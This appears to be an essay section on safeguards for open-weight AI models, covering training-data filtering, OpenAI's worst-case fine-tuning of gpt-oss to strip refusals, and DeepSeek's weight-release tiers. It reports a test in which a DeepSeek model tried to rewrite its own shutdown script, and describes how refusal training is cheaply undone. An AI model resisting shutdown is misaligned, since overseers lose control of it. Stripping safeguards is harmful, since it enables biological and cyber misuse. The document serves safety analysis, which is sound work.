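Filtering a language model's training data is an attempt to do this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without most of the available text about biological threats. They flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents. In another, for the final phase of training, they used a small model to check the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

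The researchers compared the filtered models with one trained on unfiltered data. They asked about harmless topics that stand in for dangerous biology, because testing the dangerous material directly would be risky. The filtered models did worse on those questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 rounds of fine-tuning on about 300 million word fragments of relevant text. In outside tests, safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within several hundred rounds of fine-tuning.

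This result is much better than the one Creţu and colleagues got with image models, probably because the material an attacker needs is harder to get. Ordinary pictures of children were enough to undo most of the effect of Creţu and colleagues' filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 specialist documents from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests.

Their 10,000 rounds took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so expertise and data are more serious obstacles for an attacker than computing power. But only one group has to overcome them. If that group published its documents or its retrained model, others could use them for almost nothing, much as people could download adapters from Civitai without training their own.

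A filtered model can also use information it never learned if a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, added after training, made this harder, but none of the safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They note that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so a model that only repeats it adds little. This is less reassuring if the model can also help the person act on the information.

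The experiment used models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Filtering has not always worked so well. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this reduction in biology data. This is weak evidence against filtering, because a model may still learn most of what is in a large dataset from half of it.

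Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and works poorly for general tendencies such as producing abusive language. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers, so their optimism is partly about their own method. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

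### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested it by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would substantially advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

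Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but without the resources to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

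The biology version improved considerably. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. It scored an average of 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open model in tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation. The hacking version hardly improved, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI decided that gpt-oss added little risk and released it.

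OpenAI was judging its own product, but its comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models. They may still have underestimated its absolute danger, because they had little training data for some skills and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and because attackers may find better methods after a release. The hacking results are also more than a year old and are no guide to newer models.

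These tests still examined what people can modify a model to do, which is the most important question for open weights. The developers of Wan and the other video models reported no such tests, and other language-model developers did little better. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the most downloaded language model from each of ten developers in 2025. Six mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety, but only OpenAI reported testing its model after harmful fine-tuning. Some of the others may have run such tests without publishing them.

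### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek-R1's documentation mentioned none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy for deciding when it will release weights. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission. DeepSeek rates each model separately in each area, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be unusually dangerous in one.

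| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without safety filters, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
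| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model online isn't approval to publish its weights. The distinction is sensible because the filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the download. The article also reports a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without such filters and 12% with them. A developer that tested only the online service would have seen the lower figure.

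Judging from reports of the policy, DeepSeek's tests without filters seem less demanding than OpenAI's. They show what users can get from the model as released, whereas OpenAI also tried to make its model more dangerous. DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, but training a model to refuse harmful requests would not be enough, because others can cheaply undo that training.

The tiers also depend on what other companies publish. Because of this moving baseline, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if a rival releases a more dangerous open model. 程 reports that DeepSeek will record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, and will not proceed if the remaining risk is unacceptable. That could catch a gradual increase in risk, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits,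 so outsiders can't predict what level of risk would stop a release.

They will also find it hard to check the decisions. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the ethics committee will have at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Model testers will be independent of release managers, but both work for a company that competes by publishing models.

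Licence terms add little protection. 程 says that DeepSeek's licences and acceptable-use terms cover the harms in the policy, but the company mostly uses the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what people do with a model. Even if DeepSeek wrote a stricter licence, someone planning a biological attack would have no reason to obey it.

DeepSeek's policy is more useful as a commitment to stop and check before an irreversible step. It is too new for anyone to know whether the company will withhold a model because of it. Other companies are still releasing weights. Alibaba released a new open Qwen4 model on 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published its policy, according to a headline listed beside TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

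Governments have mostly let companies decide whether to release model weights. A US agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended preparing to act as models improved. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more open source and also for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two. The same month, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought tighter rules might be coming as Chinese models approached the best closed ones. A rule that applied to every Chinese developer would do more than DeepSeek's policy, because a company that held back a model would not lose users to a less careful Chinese competitor.

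DeepSeek's policy covers four risks, and non-consensual intimate imagery is not one of them. This is understandable, since the company is known for language models and a fake nude is not a catastrophe in the policy's sense. But if Alibaba had tested its video model Wan for the same four risks, Wan could have passed every test and still become a favourite of people making sexual deepfakes.
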